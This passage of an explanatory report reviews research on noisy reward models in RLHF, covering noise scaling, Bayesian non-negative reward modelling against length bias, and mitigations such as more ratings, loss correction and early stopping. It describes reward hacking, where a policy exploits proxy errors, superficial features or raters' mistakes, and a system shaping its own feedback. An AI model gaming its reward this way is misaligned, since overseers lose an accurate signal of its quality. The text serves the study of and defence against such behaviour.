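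In experiments published in September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to define the true reward. Smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its preferences, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. In the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label at random from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted curve still explained 94.7 to 96.3% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 97.0 to 99.2% without noise. The paper's abstract gives only the noiseless range. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

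Bradley-Terry noise affects a third of the labels, but it falls mostly on close calls and tends to average out. In the theory, such noise can reduce the gain but doesn't change how the gain grows with the data. The experiment treats the large model's scores as the truth, so it doesn't test errors that human raters share. It also doesn't train a language model against the noisy proxies.

### Reward models that carry their own uncertainty

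A developer who knows which scores are less certain can make better choices. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and response B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. The expected quality is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 for A and 2 × 1/1.5 = 1.33 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. A developer can estimate these error variances by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree, but this takes a lot of compute.

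*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into a single model. The model describes each response by a set of non-negative features and multiplies each feature by a non-negative weight. Features and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and training favours solutions in which most of them are close to zero. This is meant to reduce the influence of superficial features such as length. On a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard reward model.

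With noise in 40% of the labels, the method improved on the standard model by up to 16.7% and roughly matched a standard model trained with 10 to 20% noise.

The evidence for better language models is weaker. Duan and colleagues report that training with their reward model raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one language model and 6.6 for another, but the averages they give for the starting models don't match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model in 51% of verdicts and the starting model in 31%. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a standard reward model would have done worse.

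A reward model learns its uncertainty from the same labels as its scores, so a systematic error can leave it both confident and wrong.

### Acting on an estimate

Collecting more ratings is the natural choice when raters' errors are largely independent, and the variance factor predicts how much it will help. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher true reward and less harm from over-optimisation, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did little better than chance. More ratings don't remove the errors that raters share, however, and the returns diminish quickly if Aouad and colleagues are right.

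Experiments support correcting the loss mainly when labels are flipped at random. A correction that assumes the same flip rate for every comparison should change best-of-N selection little, because it stretches the margins without changing the order of the responses. It matters more in reinforcement learning with a distance penalty. A correction can change the order if it lets error rates differ between responses, as CleanRM does. Label smoothing barely affected the two reward models that Duan and colleagues trained on 40,000 comparisons. Accuracy on data similar to the training set fell by 0.3 points for one model and rose by 0.2 for the other.

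Stopping earlier can limit the damage from errors that more ratings wouldn't fix. The guarantee comes from small environments, but Gao and colleagues provide some evidence for language models. In their experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A noise estimate alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. Experts would have to rate new responses at several points during training, and the developer would stop when the ratings no longer improved. Those ratings shouldn't also be used for training, or the model could learn to exploit the experts' errors too.

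Random noise alone is rarely a reason to reject a signal, because a factor of 0.1 still allows a real gain. There is more reason not to optimise a signal when a model could exploit its errors, or when nobody knows how large those errors are for the worst responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that a correlation between a measure and a goal is not strong evidence that maximising the measure is safe, especially if the system changes the environment that produces its feedback. Most of the support for this claim is mathematical, though OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings is consistent with it. A developer who won't train on such a signal can still use it to decide which responses experts should examine.
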